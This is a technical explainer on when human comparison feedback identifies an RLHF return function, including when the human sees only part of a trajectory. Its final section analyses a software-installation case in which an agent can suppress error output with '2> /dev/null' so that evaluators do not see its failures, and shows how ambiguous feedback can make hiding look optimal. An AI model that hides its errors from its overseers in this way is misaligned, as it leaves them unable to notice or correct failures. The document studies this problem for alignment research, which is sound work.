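# Identifying the return function from human feedback under partial observability

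## What comparisons reveal when the human sees everything

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Usually, a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. One algorithm fits a numerical score to many such choices, and another trains the system to score highly. Developers have used RLHF and its variants on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and most other well-known language models.

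Inferring a score from a person's choices can fail no matter how many choices of the same kind we collect, because two different scores may predict exactly the same choices. The risk grows when the person sees only part of what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when the choices of a person with a partial view still determine the score. Their theorem generalises an easier result about a person who sees everything, which already uses most of the same mathematics.

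### Trajectories, rewards and returns

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the environment is in one of finitely many states and the agent takes an action. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. In Lang and colleagues' version, the first state is drawn from a fixed distribution, and every episode runs for the same number of steps, T, called the horizon. The full sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T is the trajectory.

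A reward function R attaches a number to each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later, and the return G of a trajectory is the discounted total:

G(s₀, …, s_T) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γ^T R(s_T)

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each trajectory, and the policy's value, J(π), is the average return under those probabilities. An optimal policy is one with the highest J. The reward function affects J only through the return G, so knowing G for every trajectory is enough to rank all policies.

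Most of what follows uses a small example with invented numbers. An agent must choose once between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always produces a trajectory y. The gamble produces a better trajectory x half the time and a worse one, z, the other half. The safe action is worth G(y) and the gamble is worth ½G(x) + ½G(z). Nobody has written down R, so we have to infer which is larger from a person's choices between x, y and z.

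### The model of the human's choices

People are not perfectly consistent, and the usual model gives them a particular kind of inconsistency. A Boltzmann-rational person who compares trajectories x and y picks x with probability

P(x ≻ y) = σ(β(G(x) − G(y))), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The positive number β is the inverse temperature and measures how sharply the person responds to differences in return. If two trajectories have equal returns, the person picks each half the time. With β = 1, the person picks the better trajectory with probability 0.73 when the returns differ by 1, and 0.993 when they differ by 5. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking items from paired comparisons. The logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y equals β times the return of x minus the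 return of y.

Lang and colleagues say that people don't choose exactly according to this formula in practice. They defend the assumption as optimistic, since they expect the problems they find under it to be at least as bad with real people. That defence doesn't apply to positive results, because a proof that comparisons reveal G may not hold for real people if the formula is wrong.

### What "identified" means

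Whether choices reveal the return function is a question of identification, a concept that econometricians developed before machine learning adopted it. *A general theory of identification* (2020) traces the term to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 wanted to distinguish the limits imposed by finite samples from those that would remain even with unlimited data. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) treats an unknown quantity as identified if only one value of it fits both the model's assumptions and what could be learned from unlimited data of the available kind. If several values fit, no estimator can converge on the true one.

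Unlimited comparison data would determine the exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. If a person repeatedly compares trajectories x and y, the fraction of times they choose x converges to P(x ≻ y). The return function is identified if no other return function gives the same probabilities for every pair.

The number of judgements a learner needs in practice is a separate question from identifiability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Ford with establishing identifiability for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957, and cites work from 2020 on a procedure that needs on the order of N log³N comparisons for N items. If two returns differ by 10 and β = 1, the person prefers the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons. The difference is identifiable, but a learner with a thousand judgements would probably never see the worse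 trajectory preferred, and could conclude only that the gap is large.

### Recovering the returns

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, supply the result for a human who sees everything, and Lang and colleagues restate it for returns: the choice probabilities determine G on all possible trajectories up to an additive constant. The proof is short. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so it has an inverse, the log-odds function. Apply it to both sides of the choice formula and divide by β:

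G(x) − G(y) = (1/β) · log( P(x ≻ y) / (1 − P(x ≻ y)) )

Every choice probability therefore gives one difference in return. If we take any trajectory z as a reference and call its return c, the return of every other trajectory is c plus a known difference. But c stays unknown, because adding the same amount to every return changes none of the differences and so none of the probabilities. Two return functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a constant. Choosing one of them requires a convention; *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the scores sum to zero.

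The calculation below uses the example's three trajectories and β = 1. The first two probabilities are invented, and the third follows from them.

| Comparison | Probability of the first | Odds | Log-odds = difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.750 | 3 | 1.099 |
| y over z | 0.800 | 4 | 1.386 |
| x over z | 0.923 | 12 | 2.485 |

Setting G(z) = 0 gives G(y) = 1.386 and G(x) = 2.485. The safe action is worth 1.386 and the gamble is worth (2.485 + 0)/2 = 1.242, so the safe action is better by 0.144.

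The third row isn't needed to find the returns, but it can be used to check the choice model. Log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so odds multiply. The third odds must therefore be 3 × 4 = 12, which gives a probability of 12/13. If the person had chosen x over z in only 85 percent of cases, no return function would fit all three numbers, and the learner would know that the choice model was wrong. N trajectories give N(N − 1)/2 probabilities but only N − 1 differences to find, so a large set of trajectories allows many such checks.

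It also follows that a learner doesn't need most of the pairs, only enough to link every trajectory to every other through some chain of comparisons. For finite data, the requirement is slightly stricter. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for the standard estimate, which is that the comparison graph, with items as points and recorded wins as arrows, must be strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from any item to any other. The same paper warns about data sets that contain only comparisons within one domain, such as poems against poems. If no comparison links two groups of items, each group has its own free constant, and a learner can't tell how the groups rank against each other. In the example, a person who compared x with y but never saw z would leave G(z) undetermined, and therefore the value of the gamble too.

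The theorem is also restricted to possible trajectories, meaning those that can occur when the agent tries every action in every state. Rewards in parts of the environment that no episode reaches stay undetermined, which does no harm as long as the agent stays in that environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that if developers use the learned reward function in a second environment where the agent can reach those parts, its values there depend mostly on the biases of the learning algorithm.

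### Why the missing constant does no harm

Adding a constant c to the return function G changes the value of every policy from J(π) to J(π) + c, because a policy's value is an average of returns weighted by probabilities that sum to one. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. In the example, adding 10 to all three returns raises the value of the safe action to 11.386 and the value of the gamble to 11.242, so the gap is still 0.144.

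The constant has to be the same for every trajectory, which is why the fixed horizon matters. Lang and colleagues show that shifting all returns by c is the same as adding the constant c(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^(T+1)) to the reward of every state (or c/(T + 1) when γ = 1, where that fraction is undefined). With a fixed horizon, this reward adds the same amount to every return. If episodes could end early, it would add more to long trajectories than to short ones, and an agent could get a higher return just by prolonging the episode.

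The argument still holds if the return function is known only up to a separate constant for each starting state, a small extension of what the papers state for comparisons. The agent doesn't control where an episode begins, so adding a constant that depends only on the starting state changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. If a person only compares trajectories that begin in the same state, the comparison graph splits into one piece per starting state. The comparisons then identify the return function only up to one constant per piece, but they still determine the optimal policy.

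### When the temperature is unknown

The formula for recovering returns divides by β, so β must be known. Otherwise only the product βG is recoverable, because doubling β and halving every return leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same point about reward weights and choice temperature, since multiplying both by the same positive number changes no choice. It fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to one. This convention is reasonable but arbitrary, because the choices contain no information about the scale.

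So the result weakens to identifying G up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. This is still enough to find the best policy. If the learned function is aG + c with a positive, the value of every policy becomes aJ(π) + c, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the example, suppose the gamble succeeds with probability p instead of one half. It beats the safe action when p exceeds (G(y) − G(z))/(G(x) − G(z)) = 1.386/2.485, or about 0.558. Shifting or rescaling G doesn't change this ratio. The comparisons determine such ratios of differences, and a policy choice under uncertainty depends only on them.

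The noise in the human's choices makes this possible. Someone who always picked the trajectory with the higher return would reveal only the order x, y, z, and either action could still be best. Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information comes from the precise form of the Boltzmann noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

Scale does matter when training adds a second term in fixed units. Some methods, for example, reward the policy for randomness as well as for return, and Skalse and colleagues list the resulting policies as not invariant to positive scaling. In the example, a policy trained with a randomness bonus of weight 1 takes the safe action with probability σ(0.144) = 0.54. Multiplying all returns by ten raises that probability to σ(1.44) = 0.81, although no comparison could detect the change in scale if β is unknown.

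A worse problem arises if β varies between pairs, for instance because people attend more closely to some comparisons than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone cannot then separate reward from attention. For any scores that rank each pair as the majority of choices does, some set of positive sensitivities reproduces the data perfectly. For example, returns of 10, 1 and 0 for x, y and z reproduce the table's probabilities of 0.750, 0.800 and 0.923 if the sensitivities are 0.122 for x against y, 1.386 for y against z and 0.248 for x against z. Under these returns the gamble is worth 5 and the safe action 1, so the recommendation flips. If people also lean towards one option regardless of its reward, every assignment of scores fits. A single shared β is a strong assumption, and the positive result depends on it far more than on knowing β.

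### Different rewards, identical returns

The theorem is about G and promises nothing about R. Lang and colleagues give a minimal example of the gap. State a leads to state b with certainty, and then the episode ends. Let R'(a) = 1 and R'(b) = −1/γ. The return of the only trajectory is

R'(a) + γR'(b) = 1 + γ · (−1/γ) = 0.

Adding R' to any reward function changes the reward of both states but not the return. The chain has only one trajectory, so there is nothing to compare, but the same thing happens in a fork with two trajectories (this example is not in the paper). Let a lead to either b or c, with γ = ½. If the rewards of a, b and c are 0, 4 and 6, the two returns are 0 + 2 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 4, the returns are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. No comparison of trajectories can distinguish these reward functions, although they differ at every state.

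The return map Γ, which turns a reward function into its return function, is linear. Its matrix has a row for each trajectory and a column for each state, and each entry is the sum of γ^t over the times t at which that trajectory is in that state. For the fork, the rows are (1, ½, 0) and (1, 0, ½). The kernel of Γ, the set of reward functions that it sends to zero, consists of the multiples of (1, −2, −2), which is the difference between the two reward functions above. Judgments of whole trajectories can't reveal differences in the kernel, because those differences don't change any trajectory's return.

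Most such invisible changes belong to a well-known type called potential shaping. Here the reward is assigned to a transition from state s to state s' instead of to a single state. Shaping takes any function Φ on states, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. In the discounted sum over a trajectory of n transitions, all the potentials cancel except the two at the ends, which leaves γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a safe way to give a learning agent extra hints. According to the abstract, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling may produce suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

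Skalse and colleagues work with infinite trajectories and γ below 1, so the end term γⁿΦ(s_n) goes to zero and every return shifts by −Φ(s₀). With a finite horizon, the potential must be zero where the episode ends for this term to vanish. In the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the potential can also depend on the time step, so setting it to zero for all states at the last step removes the end term. The two-state chain fits this pattern if we add a final "end" state. Suppose leaving a earns R'(a) and leaving b earns R'(b), with Φ(a) = 0, Φ(b) = 1/γ and Φ(end) = 0. The first transition gets γ · (1/γ) − 0 = 1 and the second gets 0 − 1/γ, which are the two rewards in the example.

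Skalse and colleagues can therefore show that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to exactly two kinds of change, which are potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state and arbitrary changes on transitions that no episode reaches. The reward of an individual state may be mostly potential, so an engineer should be wary of reading it as a measure of what the human cares about. This ambiguity is harmless for training a policy in the same environment, so Lang and colleagues treat it as an ambiguity in the reward function but not in the behaviour that the human wants.

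### What changes when states are hidden

So far we have assumed that the person sees both trajectories in full. Now suppose y and z look the same to the person, perhaps because they differ only in a file the person never opens. The person can still compare x with what they see in both y and z, and their answer will depend on how likely they think each of the two is. The log-odds then give the difference between G(x) and a weighted average of G(y) and G(z). No comparison gives the difference between G(y) and G(z), which we need to choose between the safe action and the gamble.

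A learner that ignored the problem would treat y and z as equally good. A better-informed learner might be able to do more, since the same states appear in many trajectories and what is hidden in one comparison may show in another. At NeurIPS 2024, Leon Lang, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons asked how much unlimited comparisons still reveal about the return function if the learner knows exactly what the human believes after each possible observation.

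## The condition for identification when part of the trajectory is hidden

Lang and colleagues separate what a person believes from what they value by modelling each judgement in three steps. The trajectory produces observations, the person forms a belief about the trajectory from them, and the person then compares the returns they expect.

### From a trajectory to a choice

The observation model gives the probability P_O(o | s) that the person observes o when the state is s. Two states may produce the same observation, and one state may produce different observations on different occasions. The probability that a trajectory s₀, …, s_T produces the observation sequence o₀, …, o_T is the product P_O(o₀ | s₀) · … · P_O(o_T | s_T).

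After each observation sequence, the person assigns a probability to every possible trajectory. The belief matrix B collects these probabilities, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each trajectory. In the example, call what the person sees after x o₁, and what they see after either y or z o₂. If o₂ leaves them thinking that y and z are equally likely, the belief matrix is:

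| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| o₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Multiplying B by G (written as a column of numbers) gives the observation return B·G, the return that the person expects after each observation sequence. The returns in the example were 2.485 for x, 1.386 for y and 0 for z. The person therefore expects 2.485 after o₁ and ½ · 1.386 + ½ · 0 = 0.693 after o₂. The choice formula is the same as before, except that expected returns replace actual ones:

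P(o ≻ o') = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o')))

With β = 1, the person picks o₁ over o₂ with probability σ(1.792) = 0.857. If the person saw everything, B would be the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to the earlier one.

In this model, the policy's actions can depend on the true state, but the person sees only observations. The learner, the algorithm that infers G from the person's choices, is given β, the matrix B and the observation sequences the person compared. Giving it B is a strong assumption, since B has an entry for every combination of observation sequence and trajectory, and may differ from one person to the next. This strengthens the negative results, because a learner that can't recover G when given B can't recover it with less information. The positive results, however, may not hold for a learner with less information.

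### Where the belief could come from

A person who reasons by Bayes' rule could compute B if they knew how the environment works and had some idea of how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues write that idea as a prior B(π) over the policies the agent might be following. The person starts with the probability of each first state and each policy, weighted by how well the state explains the first observation. With every new observation, they update the probability of each history of states together with each policy:

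B(s₀…s_{t+1}, π | o₀…o_{t+1}) ∝ P_O(o_{t+1} | s_{t+1}) · [Σ_a P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a) π(a | s_t)] · B(s₀…s_t, π | o₀…o_t)

The first factor is how likely the new observation is given the new state. The sum in brackets is the chance of reaching that state if the agent follows π, and the last factor is the person's belief before the update. After the final step, the person sums the probabilities over all policies to get a probability for each trajectory. Each update reweights whole histories, so a late observation can change what the person believes about an early state.

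In the example, two people with the same return function give different feedback because they expect the agent to take the safe action at different rates. The first expects it one time in three, so before seeing anything they give x, y and z probability ⅓ each. Seeing o₂ rules out x and leaves y and z with ½ each, as in the table, and this person picks o₁ with probability 0.857. The second expects the safe action nine times in ten, so after o₂ they give y a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05) = 0.947, expect a return of 1.313 and pick o₁ with probability 0.763.

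The theorem allows each row of B to be any set of probabilities that sum to one, whether or not they come from this Bayesian calculation. The learner therefore needs to know the person's beliefs, but those beliefs don't need to be accurate. Suppose the agent always gambles, so that every o₂ comes from z. A person who gives y half the probability is badly wrong, but their choices still follow the formula with their own B, and a learner that knows this B can interpret them correctly.

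### The theorem and its proof

A return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if some reward function produces it and it would have led to the same choice probabilities as G for every pair of observation sequences. The image of the return map, im Γ, contains all the returns that some reward function can produce. The first requirement matters because a learner that knows the person's values come from rewards on states can rule out everything outside im Γ.

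The other set that matters is ker B, the kernel of the belief matrix. It contains the changes to the return function that leave the person's expected return unchanged after every observation sequence. Lang and colleagues prove that G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

G̃ = G + G' + c

for some constant c and some G' that lies in both ker B and im Γ. They call the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. Comparisons determine G up to an additive constant if and only if the ambiguity contains nothing but zero.

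The proof begins as it did for a person who sees everything. Suppose G̃ and G give the same choice probabilities. Inverting the sigmoid then gives, for every pair of observation sequences,

(B·G̃)(o) − (B·G̃)(o') = (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o').

If we fix o' and let o vary, the equation implies that B·G̃ − B·G equals the same constant c for every observation sequence. Each row of B sums to one, so B·c = c, and therefore G' = G̃ − G − c is in the kernel of B. By assumption, G̃ and G are in im Γ, and so is c, because a constant reward gives a constant return when the horizon is fixed. Since Γ is linear, G' is also in im Γ.

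For the converse, suppose G̃ = G + G' + c with G' in both sets. Then B·G̃ = B·G + c, because B·G' = 0. The constant cancels from every difference, so the choice probabilities are the same as under G.

The statement about identification needs one more step. If the ambiguity contains a nonzero G', then G + G' is feedback-compatible. B sends every constant to itself, so the only constant in its kernel is zero. G' is therefore not constant, and G + G' differs from G by more than a constant shift, which would be harmless.

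If β is unknown, the same argument applies to βG, and the scale is lost as well.

The space ker B ∩ im Γ does not depend on the true return function. Lang and Forré (2025) prove this independence for a wider class of models in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. An engineer who knows B and Γ can therefore work out what the comparisons will leave undetermined before asking the person any questions.

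### The same beliefs with and without a restriction on returns

In the example so far, the agent could start in state s and end in state a, b or c, depending on whether the trajectory is x, y or z. Each trajectory then has its own end state, so we can produce any three returns by choosing the rewards of the end states. So im Γ contains every return function. Lang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever we can order the trajectories so that each one visits a state that none of the earlier ones visited.

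The ambiguity is then the whole kernel of B, which consists of the multiples of (0, 1, −1). Raising the return of y and lowering that of z by the same amount leaves the average at 0.693. The feedback therefore fits every return function of the form

(2.485, 0.693 + t, 0.693 − t).

The true function has t = 0.693. The safe action beats the gamble only when t is above 0.597, and the comparisons contain no information about t.

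Consider a server that is up at the start and may fail at either of the next two steps, then stays down. (This example and its calculations are not in the papers.) There are again three trajectories, x (up, up, up), y (up, up, down) and z (up, down, down). The person only finds out at the end whether the server is up, so they see o₁ after x and o₂ after y or z, and we can keep the same B. The observation now depends on the whole trajectory instead of on one state at a time. The theorem still applies because its proof uses only the rows of B, and Lang and Forré allow observations of this kind from the start.

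With γ = ½, the return map has these entries:

| | up | down |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.75 | 0 |
| y | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| z | 1 | 0.75 |

Two rewards now determine three returns, so the returns must satisfy G(y) = ⅔G(x) + ⅓G(z). If up is worth 4 and down is worth 0, the returns of x, y and z are 7, 6 and 4. The person expects 7 after o₁ and 5 after o₂, and picks o₁ with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

From this one probability, the learner obtains the equation G(x) − ½(G(y) + G(z)) = 2. If we set G(z) = 0, the relation becomes G(y) = ⅔G(x) and the equation becomes G(x) − ⅓G(x) = 2. This gives G(x) = 3 and G(y) = 2, which are the true returns minus 4. The learner can therefore infer how much worse an early failure is than a late one, even though the person giving feedback could never tell the two apart.

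A return function on three trajectories is a point in three-dimensional space. In both examples, ker B is the same line through the origin. In the first environment, im Γ is the whole space, so it contains this line. In the server example, im Γ is a plane that meets the line only at the origin.

This success depends on the assumption that the person's values are a discounted sum of rewards for up and down. Suppose the person minds early failures for some additional reason, and the true returns are 7, 6 and 3. They then expect 4.5 after o₂, and the log-odds are 2.5. The learner, still using the relation, infers returns of 3.75, 2.5 and 0, while the true ones are 4, 3 and 0 after subtracting 3. The learner couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because it can fit any single probability by adjusting the reward difference. Lang and Forré allow return functions that don't come from rewards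 on states or transitions, but they still need some known structure to recover actual returns from expected ones.

### Two conditions that are stronger than necessary

When B is injective, meaning its kernel contains only zero, the ambiguity is zero and comparisons identify G in any environment with those beliefs. Injectivity isn't necessary, since comparisons also identify G in the server example, where ker B contains (0, 1, −1). This matters because injectivity often fails. A matrix with more columns than rows always has a nonzero kernel, so B can't be injective if there are more trajectories than observation sequences.

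The other sufficient condition is that the product BΓ is injective. This matrix maps a reward function to the returns that the person expects. If G' = Γ·R' is in the ambiguity, then BΓ·R' = 0, so R' = 0 and therefore G' = 0. Lang and colleagues prove that the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when BΓ is injective. BΓ is injective in the server example, so a learner could recover the difference of 4 between up and down.

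Training a policy doesn't require BΓ to be injective. In the earlier chain from a to b, Γ is not injective, so BΓ can't be either, even for a person who sees everything. There is still nothing left to learn about the return in that case.

Neither condition implies the other, and G can be identifiable when both fail. For example, if the server starts in a separate "booting" state, the three trajectories become: booting, up, up; booting, up, down; and booting, down, down. Lowering the reward of booting by 0.75 and raising the rewards of up and down by 1 changes no return, so BΓ isn't injective. B is unchanged, so it still isn't injective either. But the relation G(y) = ⅔G(x) + ⅓G(z) still holds, and the learner can recover the returns by the same calculation. Lang and colleagues give their own example of a non-injective B that doesn't prevent identification, in which two states look the same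 but lead to different delays before the person sees something informative again.

### A test using two ranks

Computing the ranks of two matrices is enough to determine whether ker B and im Γ share anything besides zero, where the rank of a matrix is the dimension of its image. The papers don't give the test in this form, but it follows from the standard fact that, for any linear map on a finite-dimensional space, the dimensions of the kernel and the image add up to the dimension of the space.

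Apply this to B, allowing only inputs from im Γ. The space of inputs has dimension rank Γ. The inputs that B sends to zero form the ambiguity. The outputs are all the vectors of the form BΓ·R, and they have dimension rank BΓ. Therefore

dim(ker B ∩ im Γ) = rank Γ − rank BΓ.

Comparisons identify G exactly when the two ranks are equal. Otherwise, the difference between them is the number of independent directions in which G can change without affecting any choice. The additive constant needs no correction because ker B never contains a nonzero constant.

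For the gamble, with the states in the order s, a, b, c, the matrices are:

| Γ | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | γ | 0 |
| z | 1 | 0 | 0 | γ |

| BΓ | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 |
| o₂ | 1 | 0 | γ/2 | γ/2 |

The ranks are 3 and 2 for any positive γ, so the ambiguity has dimension 1. For the server, BΓ has the rows (1.75, 0) and (1.25, 0.5). Both ranks are 2, so the ambiguity has dimension 0.

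When the ranks differ, an identity from Lang and Forré gives the directions of the ambiguity. The ambiguity equals Γ(ker BΓ), which is found by applying Γ to the reward functions that BΓ sends to zero. For the gamble, one such reward function is 1 at b, −1 at c and 0 elsewhere. Its return is γ · (0, 1, −1), the direction found earlier.

The rank of Γ can't exceed the number of states. With ten states and a horizon of 20, there may be as many as 10²¹ trajectories, but their returns depend on at most ten unknown rewards. This is why identification can still be possible when a large share of what happens is hidden. The rank of BΓ can't exceed the number of observation sequences. If the person only ever sees "pass" or "fail" at the end, this rank is at most 2, so comparisons can't identify G in any environment where Γ has rank 3 or more, whatever the person's beliefs.

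When the bounds don't settle whether G can be identified, the answer can depend on the person's beliefs. Suppose the person watching the server no longer learns its final state and only receives an alert if it fails at the last step. They can now recognise y, but can't tell x from z. If they give x a probability of ⅔ when there is no alert, they expect a return of ⅔G(x) + ⅓G(z), which equals G(y) for every possible reward function. They would then choose each option half the time whatever they valued, and the learner would get no information from the comparisons. Here the rank of BΓ is 1, but with any other probability it is 2, and the comparisons identify G. The belief of ⅔ may be accurate, in which case a person with a slightly mistaken belief would give the learner more information.

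Near that value, identification is of little practical use. If the person gives x a probability of 0.6, the difference of 4 between up and down produces log-odds of only 0.2, and they pick the alert over its absence 55 percent of the time. The learner has to multiply its estimate of the log-odds by 20 to get the reward difference, so an error of 0.1 in the log-odds becomes an error of 2 in the reward. The rank test doesn't distinguish this case from a well-conditioned one, because unlimited data would remove the error.

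### Fitting a reward function with known beliefs

When the ambiguity is zero, a learner can recover G from the expected returns with a linear calculation. Each row of Γ lists a trajectory's discounted visits to each state, and each row of BΓ lists the visits the person expects after an observation sequence. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity is zero if and only if every row of Γ is a weighted sum of rows of BΓ, where the weights may be negative. Applying the same weights to the expected returns gives the trajectory's return.

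For the server, the row for y is ½(1.75, 0) + ½(1.25, 0.5), and the row for z is −½(1.75, 0) + 1.5(1.25, 0.5). Applying the same weights to the expected returns of 7 and 5 gives G(y) = 3.5 + 2.5 = 6 and G(z) = −3.5 + 7.5 = 4. Lang and Forré assume in their main results that the person reports expected returns directly. Comparisons determine expected returns only up to a constant, but the weights for each trajectory sum to one, so every recovered return shifts by that same constant.

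RLHF systems don't usually solve such equations. They fit a reward function R_θ with adjustable parameters θ by minimising a loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the choices people made. Lang and colleagues keep the usual loss and change only how the model predicts a choice. For each pair of observation sequences, the algorithm computes the return of every trajectory under R_θ, averages these returns using the two relevant rows of B, and puts the difference between the averages through the sigmoid. If the person chose o_k over o'_k in comparison k, the loss is

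L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ_k log σ(β((BΓ·R_θ)(o_k) − (BΓ·R_θ)(o'_k))).

As the number of comparisons N grows, this loss approaches the average cross-entropy between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, which is smallest exactly when the two agree. If the data keep covering every pair of observation sequences and R_θ can represent every reward function, the loss is smallest exactly when the model reproduces all the choice probabilities. By the theorem, the return functions that reproduce them are G plus a constant plus an element of the ambiguity. The loss is differentiable, so an engineer can minimise it with ordinary gradient methods.

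In the server example, the predicted log-odds of o₁ over o₂ are half the difference between the rewards of up and down. The person's log-odds are 2, so the loss is smallest at the correct reward difference of 4. An algorithm that ignored B and assumed that the person saw the trajectories would infer contradictory reward differences of 8 from the choices between x and y, 2.67 from those between x and z, and 0 from those between y and z.

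The adapted loss takes a lot of computation because B has a column for every trajectory. Lang and colleagues tried it on small software-installation problems with 28 pairs of trajectories, where they could write out the whole matrix.

A larger data set doesn't help when the ambiguity is nonzero. In the gamble example, the predicted log-odds are γ(R(a) − ½R(b) − ½R(c)), so every gradient step changes the rewards of b and c by the same amount, and if both start at zero they stay equal. Training ends at the minimum loss, with equal returns for y and z. The learned function rates the gamble 0.896 above the safe action, although the safe action is better by 0.144. If the reward for b had started high enough relative to c, the learned function would have had the same loss but rated the safe action higher.

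## Two worked cases: one return function left ambiguous, one identified

Lang and colleagues apply their theorem to two small problems in which an agent installs software. In both, the person sometimes can't tell which of two trajectories occurred, so B isn't injective. Comparisons still identify the return function in one problem, but leave it ambiguous in the other.

The agent types commands in a user's terminal, and the person judges it from a log of the output. Every episode starts in state S and lasts three steps, so a trajectory has four states. When the agent quits, it enters state T and stays there. The discount factor is 1.

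### Case A: an agent that can hide its errors

The agent's task is to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. Installing the drivers always works and leads to state I. The agent can then quit or try to install CUDA. The ordinary command succeeds with probability p, leading to state W ("win"), and otherwise fails, leading to state L ("lose").

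The agent can also add "2> /dev/null" to the command, which discards error messages. The chance of success stays the same, but a success now leads to W_H and a failure to L_H, where H stands for hiding. If the agent tries CUDA without the drivers, it always fails.

The reward is 1 for I, 10 for both W and W_H, −5 for L, −5 − r for L_H, and 0 for S and T. Here r ≥ 0 is a penalty for hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues justify it by pointing out that nobody can immediately deal with a failure they don't know about.

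The log contains a message when the drivers are in place, when CUDA installs and when CUDA visibly fails. W and W_H produce the same success message, while S, T and L_H produce nothing. The eight possible trajectories therefore produce five logs:

| What the log reports | Possible trajectories | Returns | Person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | STTT, SL_HTT | 0, −5 − r | 1 − p_H, p_H |
| failure | SLTT | −5 | 1 |
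| drivers | SITT, SIL_HT | 1, −4 − r | 1 − p_H, p_H |
| drivers, failure | SILT | −4 | 1 |
| drivers, CUDA | SIWT, SIW_HT | 11, 11 | p_W, 1 − p_W |

The number p_H is the probability the person gives to a hidden failure when the log contains no mention of CUDA. The number p_W is the probability they give to the ordinary command when the log shows success.

With r = 1 and p_H = ½, the person expects a return of −2 after a log that reports only the drivers, and −4 after one that also reports a failure. With β = 1, they prefer the first log with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881. If the first log came from a run with a hidden failure, a person who prefers it is choosing an actual return of −5 over one of −4.

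### How little it takes to make hiding look best

For the log that reports CUDA, any change G' in the ambiguity must satisfy

p_W · G'(SIWT) + (1 − p_W) · G'(SIW_HT) = 0.

We can satisfy it by raising the return of SIW_HT, lowering that of SIWT to compensate, and leaving the other six returns unchanged. A reward function can produce this change because W and W_H each occur in only one trajectory. The person's choices therefore reveal the average return of the two kinds of success but not the difference between their returns, which is the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues describe.

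Suppose p = ½, r = 1 and p_W = ½. Once the drivers are in place, the ordinary command is worth ½ · 11 + ½ · (−4) = 3.5 and the command that hides errors is worth ½ · 11 + ½ · (−5) = 3. Quitting is worth 1. The person therefore wants the agent to use the ordinary command, which is worth 0.5 more than the command that hides errors.

Raising the reward of W_H by x and lowering the reward of W by x makes hiding worth 3 + ½x and the ordinary command 3.5 − ½x, so hiding looks better as soon as x exceeds 0.5. For example, a learner that assigned 9.4 to W and 10.6 to W_H would predict every choice as accurately as one that assigned the true value of 10 to both, but it would conclude that the agent should hide its errors.

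For other values, hiding looks better than the ordinary command when x is above p_W · r(1 − p)/p. The more likely the installation is to succeed, the smaller the shift needed. There is also no upper limit on x, so the comparisons are compatible with an arbitrarily high reward for success with hiding switched on.

### Equal suspicion adds a second dimension

Case A has more ambiguity than the trade between W and W_H. (The following calculation is not in the paper.) To find the rest, we can first set the rewards of S and T to zero without loss of generality. Lowering the reward of S by 3 and raising all the others by 1 changes no return, and adding a constant to every reward only shifts every return by the same amount. These two adjustments together can bring S and T to zero from any starting values.

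Five rewards remain unknown. Comparisons between five logs give only four independent differences in expected return, so at least one unknown must stay free whatever the person believes. The expected returns show when a second unknown also stays free. Let p'_H be the person's suspicion after an empty log, and let p_H now apply only to the log that reports the drivers.

| What the log reports | Expected return |
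|---|---|
| nothing | p'_H · R(L_H) |
| failure | R(L) |
| drivers | R(I) + p_H · R(L_H) |
| drivers, failure | R(I) + R(L) |
| drivers, CUDA | R(I) + p_W · R(W) + (1 − p_W) · R(W_H) |

The difference between the two logs with a visible failure is R(I). The difference between the log with only the drivers and the empty log is

R(I) + (p_H − p'_H) · R(L_H).

If the person is equally suspicious of both logs, this difference equals R(I), and one of the four comparisons is redundant. The ambiguity then has dimension 2. The rank test gives the same answer, since Γ has rank 6 and BΓ has rank 4. For any number u, we can raise the return of both hidden failures by (1 − p_H)u and lower the return of both trajectories in which the agent quits without trying CUDA by p_H · u. This leaves the averages for the two ambiguous logs and all other returns unchanged.

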